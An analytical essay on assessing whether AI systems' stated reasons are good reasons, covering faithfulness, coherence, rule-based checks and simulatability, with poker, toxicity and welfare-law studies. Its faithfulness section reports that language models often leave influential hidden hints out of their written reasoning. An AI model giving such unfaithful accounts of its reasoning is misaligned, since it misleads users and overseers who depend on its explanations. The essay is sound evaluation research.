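# Assessing whether AI systems' stated reasons are good reasons for their outputs

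## What a good reason is and how a stated reason can fail

AI systems that work in language often give reasons for what they produce. For example, a chatbot may recommend a medicine and list grounds for the choice, or a screening program may reject an application and add a paragraph explaining why. The output is the system's answer, decision or action, and a stated reason is a consideration the system offers in words to support it. The justification is the whole text in which the system defends its output to a reader. Many of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Some of them also write a reasoning trace before they settle on an output, and people can sometimes read it.

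Assessing a stated reason means asking whether it supports the output. Much of the research on explaining AI addresses the related question of what produced the output. When Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter surveyed the field in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), much of it consisted of fitting simple models to complicated ones to approximate the criteria behind a decision. One common method assigns a single weight to each feature of a case, such as a person's age. In some versions, the weight indicates how much the decision would change if the feature changed slightly. That is useful to know, but it does not show whether age should count. For language models, the causal question has largely become one of faithfulness, which is whether a stated reason reports what actually produced the output.

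People have good grounds for asking either question. Someone who suspects that her application was rejected because of her surname needs to know the cause, and good arguments for the rejection won't tell her that. But *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) says that a person who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants "reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense". A reason can make sense of an answer and still be false, or it can be true but much too weak to support the answer.

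### Three questions about one output

Philosophers of action distinguish several things that ordinary speech calls reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acts, while a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or belief, whether or not anyone notices it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates these distinctions with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing, but nothing counts in favour of the killing.

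For an AI system the corresponding questions are what caused the output, what the system offers in its support, and what does support it. The cause lies in the model's training, the prompt and the computation that turned them into text. The offer is the stated reason. The support, if there is any, lies in the facts of the case, and it would lie there even if the system had written nothing. (People misreport their motives, so for them too the offer is one thing and the motivating reason another. Whether a machine has motivating reasons at all is a separate dispute, and assessing a stated reason does not require an answer to it.)

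An accurate account of what caused a decision can be useless as support for it. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) discuss agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They object that such an agent has no real justification for a decision beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". That may well be how the decision came about, but it gives nobody a reason to think the decision is right.

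Normative reasons can also be outweighed. You have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, and a reason not to if it will embarrass someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls each a pro tanto reason, one that counts to some extent, and whether you ought to tell the joke depends on whether one outweighs the other. So a stated reason can be true and relevant even when the output is wrong.

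Other considerations carry no weight at all. Knoks and Slavkovik imagine someone who must choose between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is relevant to the choice, but the fact that the doctors have brown eyes is not. A donor who gives because of the brown eyes has done the right thing but, in the phrase they borrow, has failed to get things right. Likewise, a machine's decision can be correct even when its stated reason is poor.

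### Faithful reasons and good reasons

In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a reason to introduce it and her reason for introducing it. A corrupt Chancellor might instead introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not a reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce it.

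- The honest Chancellor cites child obesity. Her stated reason is faithful and good.
- The corrupt one, in an unguarded moment, cites her husband's company. Her stated reason is faithful and bad.
- The corrupt one cites child obesity. Her stated reason is unfaithful and good: it had no part in her decision, and it supports the tax exactly as well as it did when her honest colleague gave it.
- The corrupt one claims that the tax will bring down rents. Her stated reason is unfaithful and bad.

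Of the possible combinations, people find it hardest to accept that a stated reason can be unfaithful and still good. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reasons for Action*, gives a human example of how this is possible. Lancelot campaigns to save the rainforest, which he cares little about, because he hopes to impress Guinevere. There may be excellent reasons for what he does, but they play no part in explaining why he does it. In the same entry, Galahad does something quite pointless because of false beliefs and crazy desires, so his reasons fully explain his conduct without justifying it.

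Language models seem to give unfaithful reasons often. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models often relied on hidden cues and left them out of their written reasoning. It also cites later work by Chen and colleagues, in which newer reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that a model has no access to the internal processes that generate its output. It adds that faithfulness is hard to test. The same model can give a different answer and a different explanation when it is run again on identical input, so a single run provides little evidence.

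This happens with people too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites the finding that people give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes someone has secretly manipulated. It concludes that a plausible rationale is no evidence about the source of a decision.

A stated reason can support an output even if it does not report what produced that output. If a hint leads a model to the right answer and the model then prints a valid proof, a reader can still rely on the proof for that answer. But the reader cannot use the proof to predict what the model will do in the next case. Someone who knows that obesity was never the Chancellor's motive for the tax will not expect her to drop it if it turns out to have no effect on obesity. Similarly, a model whose stated reason played no part in producing its output may produce that output again where the reason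 does not hold.

### Coherence, and responding to reasons

A stated reason can fail by conflicting with other things the system has written. It can also be consistent with all of them and still fail because no facts support it. Philosophers of rationality draw a closely related distinction between structural rationality, which is coherence among one's own beliefs, intentions and judgments, and substantive rationality, which is responding properly to the reasons one has.

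*Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021) introduces two kinds of irrationality through the example of Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. All his evidence is against his being Superman, so he is substantively irrational. But Tom also believes that he cannot fly, having tried several times. This belief is well supported, but it contradicts what follows from the other two, which is a second fault. His brother Tim also believes that he is Superman, but thinks he can fly. Tim holds more beliefs against the evidence than Tom does, but his beliefs fit together better.

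The phrase "the reasons one has" is still vague, so the two philosophers clarify it with a case from Bernard Williams, in which someone holding a glass of petrol believes it is gin and tonic. In the disguised version, a barman has served the drink, and it looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the obvious version, the glass is in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol, but the drinker still believes it is gin and tonic. What the drinker has reason to do depends on whether one goes by the facts, the evidence or the drinker's beliefs.

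| Kind of reason | Disguised petrol | Obvious petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-relative | Refrain | Refrain |
| Evidence-relative | Drink | Refrain |
| Belief-relative | Drink | Drink |

Only the evidence-relative row fits the ordinary use of "irrational". Nobody would call the barman's customer irrational for drinking, because he could not have known, but the man in the garage plainly is irrational. So Fogal and Worsnip tie substantive rationality to evidence-relative reasons, though they admit that the idea is hard to make precise. The distinction matters for AI systems too. Suppose someone pastes a forged laboratory report into a prompt, and the model recommends a drug because of it. The model's stated reason may be good relative to the evidence in the prompt, even though it is worthless relative to the facts. A patient deciding whether to take the drug should care about the facts, while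 an engineer deciding whether the model handles evidence well might reasonably consider only the evidence in the prompt.

One of the two kinds of rationality might be a special case of the other. John Broome argues that rationality consists in coherence alone. But by that standard the man in the garage has made no mistake, because he believes that the glass holds gin and tonic, wants a gin and tonic, and drinks. A defender of Broome's view might reply that the man's belief clashes with what he smells, and that this clash is also a form of incoherence.

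Fogal and Worsnip counter this with an example of two forecasters in August 2020, stipulating that the evidence does not justify 95 per cent confidence in a Biden presidency. One forecaster overestimates the strength of the evidence and becomes 95 per cent confident. The other judges that the evidence does not support 95 per cent confidence but is 95 per cent confident anyway. Both handle the evidence badly, but only the second has a level of confidence that conflicts with her own judgement of the evidence. A definition of incoherence broad enough to cover both forecasters would obscure this difference.

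Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord take the opposing view that rationality consists entirely in responding to reasons. On their view, whenever someone's attitudes conflict, at least one of them lacks sufficient support from the evidence, so there is no need to count incoherence as a separate fault. Fogal and Worsnip think that conflicting attitudes can all have sufficient support, but their argument does not depend on this. We first learn that Tom believes he is Superman, which his evidence does not support, and then that he believes he cannot fly, which it does. If unsupported attitudes are the only faults, Tom has one fault, though he seems to have two, and he does no worse than Tim in any respect, even though Tom is incoherent.

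Structural rationality isn't a matter of responding to belief-relative reasons either, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is incoherent even though none of those preferences is a belief.

The argument depends heavily on an intuition about how many mistakes Tom makes, and it is unlikely to persuade a reader who doesn't share that intuition. Broome thinks philosophers invented the substantive sense of "rational", and Kiesewetter has argued that there is no genuine requirement to be coherent as such. This disagreement over the word "rational" matters little for judging stated reasons. An evaluator can find incoherence by comparing the system's statements with each other, but has to learn something about the case to find that a reason lacks support.

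Two hands in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) each show one fault without the other. GPT-4o held a king and a ten, and its reasoning wrongly classed the hand as weak and favoured folding. The small model Qwen2.5-3B held a three and a ten. It correctly reasoned that the hand was poor and that folding was the best move, but then it raised. Both models are old by now, and two hands are too few to show how often either fault occurs. A reader needs some knowledge of poker to notice GPT-4o's mistake, but can notice Qwen's by comparing its reasoning with its move.

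Coherence is also easy to achieve, which is a reason not to rely on it. Philippa Foot wrote that a man who rejects morality can be convicted "of villainy but not of inconsistency", and she concluded that his actions need not be irrational. Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, replies that she has shown only that they need not be structurally irrational, or incoherent. The villain may still be responding very badly to the reasons he has.

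Restoring coherence can even make things worse. Huck Finn believes that he ought not to help Jim escape from slavery, but intends to help him anyway. He could become coherent by dropping the belief or by deciding not to help Jim. The second would be worse, but coherence alone does not favour either.

### Belief-relative reasons and subjective reasons

The terminology for the belief-relative row of the petrol table is inconsistent. Many philosophers call belief-relative reasons "subjective reasons". Others use that phrase for evidence-relative reasons, which some epistemologists call "objective". Derek Parfit uses the two words to separate reasons that depend on our desires from reasons that do not. Fogal and Worsnip abandon "subjective" for this purpose, which leaves the word free for its plain sense, in which a subjective reason is one that counts only given someone's own tastes or outlook.

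The man in the garage has a belief-relative reason to drink. His belief about what is in the glass is false, and he could correct it by sniffing. A woman who leaves a real gin and tonic untouched because she dislikes the taste is not mistaken about anything. Her reason is subjective, and it gives the person at the next table no reason to leave his own drink.

### Four failures in one rejected application

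Consider an invented example. A grant programme's rule is to fund any applicant who has a written plan and a budget under 10,000. The model that screens applications has stated this rule to applicants. It then rejects someone who has a written plan and a budget of 8,000, and under the rejection stands one of these sentences:

- The budget is too high.
- The plan has two spelling mistakes.
- The project is unexciting.
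- In my experience, applications with this tone usually fail.

"The budget is too high" is an inconsistent reason, one that conflicts with a rule the system has stated or accepted, or with its use of the same reason elsewhere. It would also be inconsistent if the model had funded someone else with a budget of 9,000. A reader can detect the inconsistency by comparing the reason with the rule, without an opinion on what a sensible budget would be. Unlike in Huck Finn's case, where either side of the conflict could be revised, the model cannot resolve this conflict by changing the limit, because the rule belongs to the programme.

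Suppose instead that the model has misread the form, and its justification gives the budget as 80,000. This is a different failure. The stated reason now agrees with the rule, and relative to the misreading there is a reason to reject, much as the man in the garage has a belief-relative reason to drink. But the sentence is false, and the rejection has no support. So one sometimes has to read the rest of the justification to classify a stated reason.

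The spelling mistakes are a weak reason. A reason is weak if it is false or doubtful, irrelevant, or insufficient for the conclusion, and logicians' criteria for a cogent argument distinguish these defects more finely. The mistakes may be there, and a careless plan may be a faint sign of careless work to come, but that is not nearly enough to turn down a project. This failure is substantive, so an assessor has to know or find out something about plans and projects to see it. A model that rejected every plan with two spelling mistakes, under a published rule, would be consistent, like Tim, whose beliefs fit together very well, but its reason would still be weak.

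"Unexciting" is a subjective reason. It may sincerely express somebody's taste, and taste is an acceptable basis for choosing one's own holiday. But an applicant who finds the project thrilling has no mistake to correct and no reason to accept the verdict, and an assessor with different tastes would not share the only reason for it.

The remark about tone is an uncheckable reason because other people have no practical way to check whether it is true or how strong it is. It might be true, and tone might even predict failure well, but the applicant cannot tell, because nobody has said what the tone is, which past applications the model is referring to or how they turned out. If the programme published a record of past applications and their results, people could check the reason and might find it strong or weak.

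A subjective or uncheckable reason fails when it is given to people who have no cause to share it or no means of examining it. The structural/substantive distinction does not quite capture either problem. Someone's taste can be coherent and a proper basis for their own choices, and a claim nobody else can examine can be true and fit everything else its author believes.

Real systems show some of these failures without others. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) examined the reasons that several models gave for calling a text toxic or harmless. The reasons were highly plausible, but every model except the largest, Llama-70B, failed to uphold its own reasons when prompted again, which is a failure of consistency. Even Llama-70B gave inconsistent responses when asked whether a single toxic reason would be enough. Irrelevant replies, a kind of weakness, were a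 particular problem with Ministral-8B and the smallest model, Llama-3B. Because these models are small or ageing, the results are better evidence that the failures are distinct than of how often they occur in current systems.

A single reason can also fail in several ways. "Unexciting" is both subjective and weak, because excitement has no bearing on whether the applicant has a plan and a budget under 10,000. All four sentences conflict with the rule in a broad sense, because the rule applies to "any applicant" and does not allow this rejection on any ground. But only the complaint about the budget contradicts the rule's limit.

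If the programme had only asked the model to pick good projects, the spelling complaint would no longer conflict with any rule, but it would still be a weak reason, and the remark about tone would still be uncheckable. Fixing one failure may therefore leave another in place. For example, if the programme changed its rule to exclude misspelt plans, the spelling complaint would be consistent with the rule but no better as a reason.

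## Checking a reason against the system's own rules and other answers

A reason given for one case usually applies to others. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives the example of a man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast. The man implies that he carries one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because her patient has high cholesterol implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe one in all similar cases, although other reasons may outweigh it in some.

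Courts do the same thing with larger consequences. When a father sued over a sand pile that had suffocated his son, the California Supreme Court explained why sand piles in general are not "attractive nuisances", the legal term for hazards that tempt children. A reason that supports another reason applies even more broadly. The US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on selling contraceptives because such bans restrict privacy. Lawyers could then appeal to privacy in cases unrelated to contraception.

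Schauer concludes that giving a reason is a little like making a promise. If I tell a friend that I give to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, he may ask whether I will also give to his charity, which does the same. I can still refuse, perhaps because the charities differ in some other way or because I have run out of money. But I owe him an answer, because I am presumptively committed to my reason, meaning that it holds unless I can show why it doesn't apply. Lawyers call a court "unprincipled" when it won't follow its own reasons. Schauer's example is *Shelley v. Kraemer*, in which the Supreme Court held that private racial discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever the state's courts enforce it. The Court then declined to apply that reasoning in later cases about wills, trusts and trespass.

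The commitment holds even if the stated reason is unfaithful. Schauer thinks many judicial opinions give legal support for decisions judges reached on other grounds, and those opinions still commit the court. So an assessor can hold an AI system to its stated reason without knowing what produced the output.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that reason-giving in law works mainly by influencing human decision makers, who care about their reputation, their colleagues' approval and the risk that someone will review their decision. Lawyers also quote a court's earlier reasons back to it, whereas a language model usually has its earlier reasons available only if someone puts them in the prompt. Whether norms of coherence bind a model at all is disputed, but an assessor can still treat a stated reason as a commitment and test the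 system's other answers against it, even if the commitment does nothing to restrain the system.

### Turning a reason into a rule

The test is easiest to see with the grant programme from the previous section, whose rule was to fund any applicant with a written plan and a budget under 10,000. The model rejects an applicant whose budget is 8,000 and writes that the budget is too high. An assessor can proceed as follows:

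1. Write down the rule. Here the programme has published one. Otherwise the assessor has to generalise the stated reason.
2. Check the inputs, which means finding out both what the budget is and what figure the model used.
3. Apply the rule to those inputs, without looking at the output.
4. Compare the result with what the model did.
5. Change one input, or take another applicant, and do it again.

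The second step separates a misapplied rule from a rule correctly applied to a misread figure, as when the model took 8,000 for 80,000.

When a system hasn't published its rule, writing one down is hard because the stated reason doesn't specify how general the rule is. Schauer discusses *MacPherson v. Buick*, in which Judge Cardozo held manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products. A rule about car manufacturers, or even about Buick alone, would have produced the same outcome. Similarly, if a model rejects someone for "lack of experience", an assessor could read this as a rule against anyone who lacks any relevant experience, and would soon find that the model has broken it. But a rule that mentioned the applicant's name and postcode could never conflict with the model's other answers. It seems fairer to ask the system which other cases its reason covers before showing it any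 of them.

Some systems might respond by keeping every reason very narrow. Schauer notes that courts sometimes do this deliberately, because a broad reason limits what they can decide later. But nobody learns much about the next case from a narrow reason.

### Checks inside a single answer

A single answer can contain a rule, the inputs and a conclusion, in which case the reason can be checked without looking at other answers. Poker is useful for studying this because the inputs are numbers. A player facing a bet compares the pot odds with the equity of the hand. The pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after the player pays. With 15 chips in the pot and 10 to pay, they are 10/25, or 0.4. Equity is roughly the share of the pot that the hand would win on average. If equity is higher than the pot odds, paying to stay in is profitable on average.

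Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves. In the main diagnostic, the model wrote four labelled lines before each move: its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in without raising. A program estimated the true equity from 500 simulated deals and used a similar rule to choose a reference move.

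The models almost always made the move they had announced. When they stated a decision on a labelled line, the move contradicted it in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang also inferred the decision from the free text by searching for phrases such as "should raise". This gave mismatch rates of 26.4 per cent for Claude and 22.0 per cent for Gemini, largely because it counted moves the model had only mentioned in passing as decisions. If a study reports that a system often contradicts its own conclusion, it is worth checking how the researchers extracted that conclusion.

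The announced decision followed less reliably from the lines above it. In one hand, Claude Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It had just written down a rule that requires a raise whenever equity is above 0.217, but it called, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents". A reader can find this fault without an outside standard because the model wrote out all the premises.

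Over 150 hands, Claude Haiku gave 1,928 fully readable answers, and 62.1 per cent of them matched the reference move. Wang could diagnose 653 of the 731 answers that differed, and later diagnosed 466 differing answers from DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason before it answers.

| Diagnosis of the departure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
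| Plausible inputs, rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Claude Haiku misapplied rules in 218 moves, and in 99.5 per cent of these it was too cautious, calling, checking (staying in without betting) or folding when the rule required a raise. Most of these decisions were not close, as the stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err about equally in both directions, so vague worries about the hand must be overriding the rule.

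I am less sure about the 99.5 per cent figure than about the rest, because a player who should raise can only err by being too cautious.

Raising is the boldest move available, so the figure depends on how often the rule required a raise. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with almost any hand.

A follow-up experiment better supports Wang's interpretation. Wang told Claude Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand, and the share of decisions in which it misapplied the rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent. The instruction would not have helped so much if the model couldn't do the comparison. Most of the remaining misapplications were still cautious.

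Wang describes the check as independent of the reference policy because it compares the model's lines only with each other. Each comparison is independent, but the count is not, because Wang looked for misapplied rules only among moves that departed from the reference. The total therefore leaves out any misapplied rule that happened to produce the reference move.

The rule also came from the prompt, and the model copied it out. The model accepted the rule by restating it, so the conflict is a real inconsistency, but it tells us little about whether models keep to principles they came up with themselves. The rule is crude and ignores how opponents will react. A good player might think "marginal strength against multiple opponents" is a decent reason to call. The call itself may have been fine, but the justification fails because it restates a rule that leaves no room for that reason.

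### Reasons without a numerical rule

Most stated reasons don't come with thresholds, so *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* instead asks models about the logical role of their own reasons. The model first decides whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons. The researchers then show it the text and the list again and ask whether the list needs anything more, either from the text or from outside knowledge. Finally, if the model called the text toxic, they ask whether each reason would be sufficient alone. If it called the text harmless, they remove one reason at a time and ask whether the rest need supplementing, which shows whether the model treats the missing reason as necessary.

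Llama-70B was the only model that mostly upheld its reasons, doing so for more than 90 per cent of the texts. Llama-8B rated its reasons sufficient for about 40 to 60 per cent of texts, but added more reasons at least 80 per cent of the time. This looks like a contradiction, but a mild one, because adding reasons doesn't withdraw the original ones.

The tests of individual reasons depend on a standard that the researchers stipulated. Under this standard, a single toxic element makes a text toxic, so every reason for calling it toxic should be sufficient alone, while a text is harmless only if every reason for thinking so holds. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-8B averaged 0.363 for sufficiency, and Llama-70B scored between 0.06 and 0.14 depending on the dataset. But a model might call a message toxic because it mocks someone's accent, comes from a stranger and is the tenth that day. The last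 two reasons support the judgment but aren't sufficient alone, and a model would lose points for correctly saying so.

A good score can also mislead. Ministral-8B had the best average necessity score, 0.297, because its responses nearly always called for more reasons, whatever its decision about the text. Across all five datasets, it rated its original reasons as sufficient only three times. The scores also depend on the probability the model assigned to its own words and how much its new reasons differed from the old ones, so they aren't simple counts of contradictions.

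How a reason relates to a conclusion is less open to dispute when a law specifies it. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) tested explanations of decisions about CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. They used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to translate the regulations into logical formulas and then each explanation into the same vocabulary. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions among formulas, then checked whether the law, the facts, the explanation and the outcome were consistent with one another. If they weren't, it returned a small set of conflicting provisions.

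In one case, San Diego County stopped benefits for a man living alone because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41, which was above the $2,082 limit. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but left the explanation unchanged, the solver reported a conflict and cited the provision on gross income.

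The test used 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver classified the original and altered versions correctly in every category except student status, where its accuracy was 90 per cent. It was worse at identifying the provisions responsible. Its scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a measure that penalises both missed and superfluous provisions, where 1 is perfect.

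These results show that the method works on contradictions the researchers created by reversing outcomes. Citing excess income as the reason for an approval is an especially obvious contradiction. The study doesn't report how many real notices broke the law. The explanations came from county notices quoted in appeal decisions, and there is no evidence that an AI system wrote them. The researchers argue that the method works however the decision was made, which seems right, but explanations from a language model might be harder to translate into formulas. The formulas also leave out welfare law's vague standards and room for discretion.

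"No contradiction" means only that the explanation and the law can both be true. If a county stopped someone's benefits because she owned a bicycle, and the regulations didn't mention bicycles, the solver might find no contradiction unless other facts on file made her eligible. To test whether a reason is enough for an outcome, one should assume the opposite outcome and check whether the law and the facts rule it out. The researchers' reversed cases come close to this test, but their formulas also include the explanation's own claim that income above the limit means ineligibility. A proper test of support would have to leave that claim out, because it would contradict an approval even if the law didn't.

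### Checks across cases

When an answer contains no explicit rule, an assessor can still ask what the reason implies about other outputs. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation lets someone predict what the system will do when the input changes. Usually, a judge (a person or another model) sees a question and the system's answer, then predicts the system's answer to an altered question, once with the explanation and once without. The difference in accuracy measures the explanation's benefit.

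Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did this with yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They altered the questions, for example by changing "all birds" to "some birds" or by swapping a key term for a related one. Explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 helped AI judges predict the models' answers. Human judges saw only GPT-4's explanations, and these also improved their predictions. The weaker of two AI judges became more accurate by about 0.30 on average, and the stronger one by about 0.15. It made little difference whether the model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

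Some of that gain probably has little to do with insight into the model. An explanation that mentions when Aristotle lived also gives the judge information about Aristotle, which would help explain why the weaker judge gained more. The judges also had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so explanations may have made them more willing to guess as well as better at it. On one type of altered question, the stronger judge was already right 62.7 per cent of the time without an explanation, which left less room for improvement.

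Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, because they found no benefit from any of the explanatory tools they tested. Their pipeline searches for odd behaviour in responses to real prompts and edits the prompts to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A language model then had to predict whether edits like this one would change the behaviour. It did no better with tools that read the target model's internal activity than with the transcript alone.

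Hong and Roth compared giving judges the model's own explanation with giving them none. Karvonen and colleagues included the transcript in both conditions, along with anything the model had written about its reasons, and tested whether readings of the model's internals added anything. Their result is therefore not evidence that stated reasons are useless for prediction. A side finding is more relevant to that question, because in models that reason before answering, their pipeline found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning trace. The models in Hong and Roth's study are fairly old, and yes/no trivia is a favourable setting, so the gains they found may not carry over to newer systems doing longer tasks.

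A statement can predict a system's outputs perfectly without being a good reason for them. For example, "The parameters are called max and min" predicts Gemma's error very well, but it is no reason to believe what Gemma wrote about the code. Simulatability measures whether a reason fits the system's other outputs, but an assessor also wants to know whether the reason supports the output it was given for.

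### Four rejections out of seven

To apply the same check to an invented example, suppose the grant programme drops its old rule and asks the model only to pick good projects. The model writes that it rejects applicants without matching funds, which means money from another source to add to the grant. An auditor finds that the model rejected four of the seven applicants without matching funds, so the stated reason correctly predicts 57 per cent of those outputs.

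This shows that the model doesn't follow a rule of always rejecting such applicants, though a single exception would have shown that too. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model departs from the reason. If the seven were a random sample, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 84 per cent.

The 57 per cent also means little without the rejection rate for applicants who had matching funds. If the model rejected 12 of those 21 applicants, their rate is also 57 per cent, and knowing whether an applicant had matching funds doesn't help predict a rejection. If it rejected only 2, the lack of matching funds predicts rejection fairly well, though not as well as the model's wording suggests.

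The auditor could then add matching funds to each of the four rejected applications, change nothing else, and run each one several times, since a model may answer differently on identical input. If the rejections turn into acceptances, matching funds made a difference. If they don't, the absence of matching funds may still have counted, because the applications may have other defects that also led to rejection.

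None of this shows whether matching funds ought to matter. The model could raise its score from 57 to 100 per cent by rejecting the other three applicants, who may have had the best projects.

### Rankings and moral verdicts

Moral judgements allow similar checks. To test transitivity, for example, an assessor asks a model which of two acts is worse, for every pair in a set. If the model ranks A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it should rank A as worse than C. Two of the eight possible ways to answer the three questions about A, B and C form a cycle, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The assessor should compare the model's rate of cycles with that figure, and repeat each question to check that the answers are stable.

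The stated reasons help locate the fault. Suppose the model ranks A as worse than B because A harms more people, B as worse than C because B breaks a promise, and C as worse than A because C is deliberate. Each reason sounds acceptable for its own pair. But by Schauer's argument, if the number of people harmed counts against A in the first comparison, it should also count against A in the third. Either the fact that C is deliberate outweighs it there, and the model should be able to explain why, or the model failed to take it into account.

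For moral verdicts on single cases, it helps to separate stability from coherence. A system is stable if it gives the same verdict when it meets the same case again, and coherent if its verdicts on related cases fit each other and its stated principles. A model that always approves of a nurse's white lie and always condemns a doctor's identical one is stable but incoherent, unless it can name a relevant difference. A model that approves of each lie half the time has no settled verdicts to compare. (Verdicts that move with the wording of the case or with pressure from the user are a further problem.)

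### When an inconsistency is acceptable

Requiring a system's answers to cohere across cases assumes that the right answers cohere. This is reasonable in a subject like chemistry, where someone who knows many truths can use them to catch errors and fill gaps. But Matthieu Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) that normative truths, which concern what to value and how to act, may not form such a system. It may be right to tell one friend a painful truth and to spare another, with no formula that covers both cases.

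If Queloz is right, a model's verdicts aren't shown to be mistaken just because an assessor can't fit them under one principle. A direct clash between two similar cases is better evidence of a fault, such as when a model funds one of two identical applications and rejects the other for a reason that applies to both. But a lenient assessor could excuse almost anything by saying that values don't form a tidy system.

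Schauer's idea of a presumptive commitment offers a way to limit this. Whoever departs from a stated reason has to supply a distinction that justifies doing so. The distinction has to be real and relevant to the purpose of the original reason, and the system has to apply it in other cases. Suppose the three applicants who got grants without matching funds were all newly founded groups. If the purpose of requiring matching funds is to show that a group can raise money, the exception makes sense, because a new group has had little chance to show this. It would not make sense if one of the four rejected applicants were also a new group with no other relevant difference. Since three applicants nearly always have something in common, the auditor should test the amended rule on new applications before accepting it.

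Some exceptions are reasonable, but the system doesn't have the authority to make them. Schauer describes a debate between H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Fuller asked whether the rule would also ban a truck that formed part of a war memorial, and he thought nobody could apply it sensibly without considering its purpose. The opposing worry is who gets to decide that applying a rule would be absurd. On that view, following the rule's words even when the result is poor may be better than letting each official make exceptions.

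An organisation that uses a model has to make the same choice. It can let the model depart from a rule when the model can draw a good distinction, or it can require strict application and decide on any exceptions itself. Wang's instruction to apply the poker rule mechanically requires strict application, so a model that calls because its hand looks marginal has broken the rule, even if a good player would also have called.

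## Questioning a reason when there is no agreed right answer

An assessor could check a reason against Wang's poker rule or California's regulations, but many decisions have no such rule. Once the grant programme has dropped its budget limit and asked the model only to pick good projects, two sensible people can read the same application and disagree, with no answer key to settle it. An assessor can still question the model about its reason and see how much of it holds up. Informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, offers standards for doing this.

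### What a cogent argument needs

A common standard comes from the philosopher Trudy Govier. As Allen (2013), in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*, explains, she calls an argument cogent if it meets three conditions:

- Its premises are acceptable, meaning that it is reasonable for the person the argument addresses to accept them.
- They are relevant, meaning that their truth would count in favour of the conclusion.
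- Together they provide adequate grounds, meaning enough reason to make it rational to accept the conclusion.

A premise may be acceptable because it is common knowledge or is supported by reliable testimony, a proper appeal to experts or a cogent argument of its own. It is unacceptable if it contradicts common knowledge or another premise, or if it is too vague for anyone to tell what evidence would bear on it. "The project lacks vision" is probably too vague. Govier also rules out premises that only someone who already accepted the conclusion would believe, as when a model rejects an application because it "does not merit support".

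A false premise can be relevant, because relevance depends on what would follow if the premise were true. When the model misread a budget of 8,000 as 80,000, its premise was false but relevant, since a budget of 80,000 would have counted against the applicant under the old rule.

An argument can meet the first two conditions and still lack adequate grounds. *Practical Reasoning Arguments* (Macagno and Walton, 2018) quotes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which the premise is that blowing up a house is a way of killing a fly. The premise is true, and for someone who wants a fly dead it counts in favour of blowing up the house. Nobody would accept that conclusion, because the argument ignores the damage the explosion would do and the existence of fly swatters. Citing spelling mistakes as the reason for rejecting the grant application was a milder case of the same fault. Premises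 that have no bearing on a conclusion, however, can never give enough reason for it.

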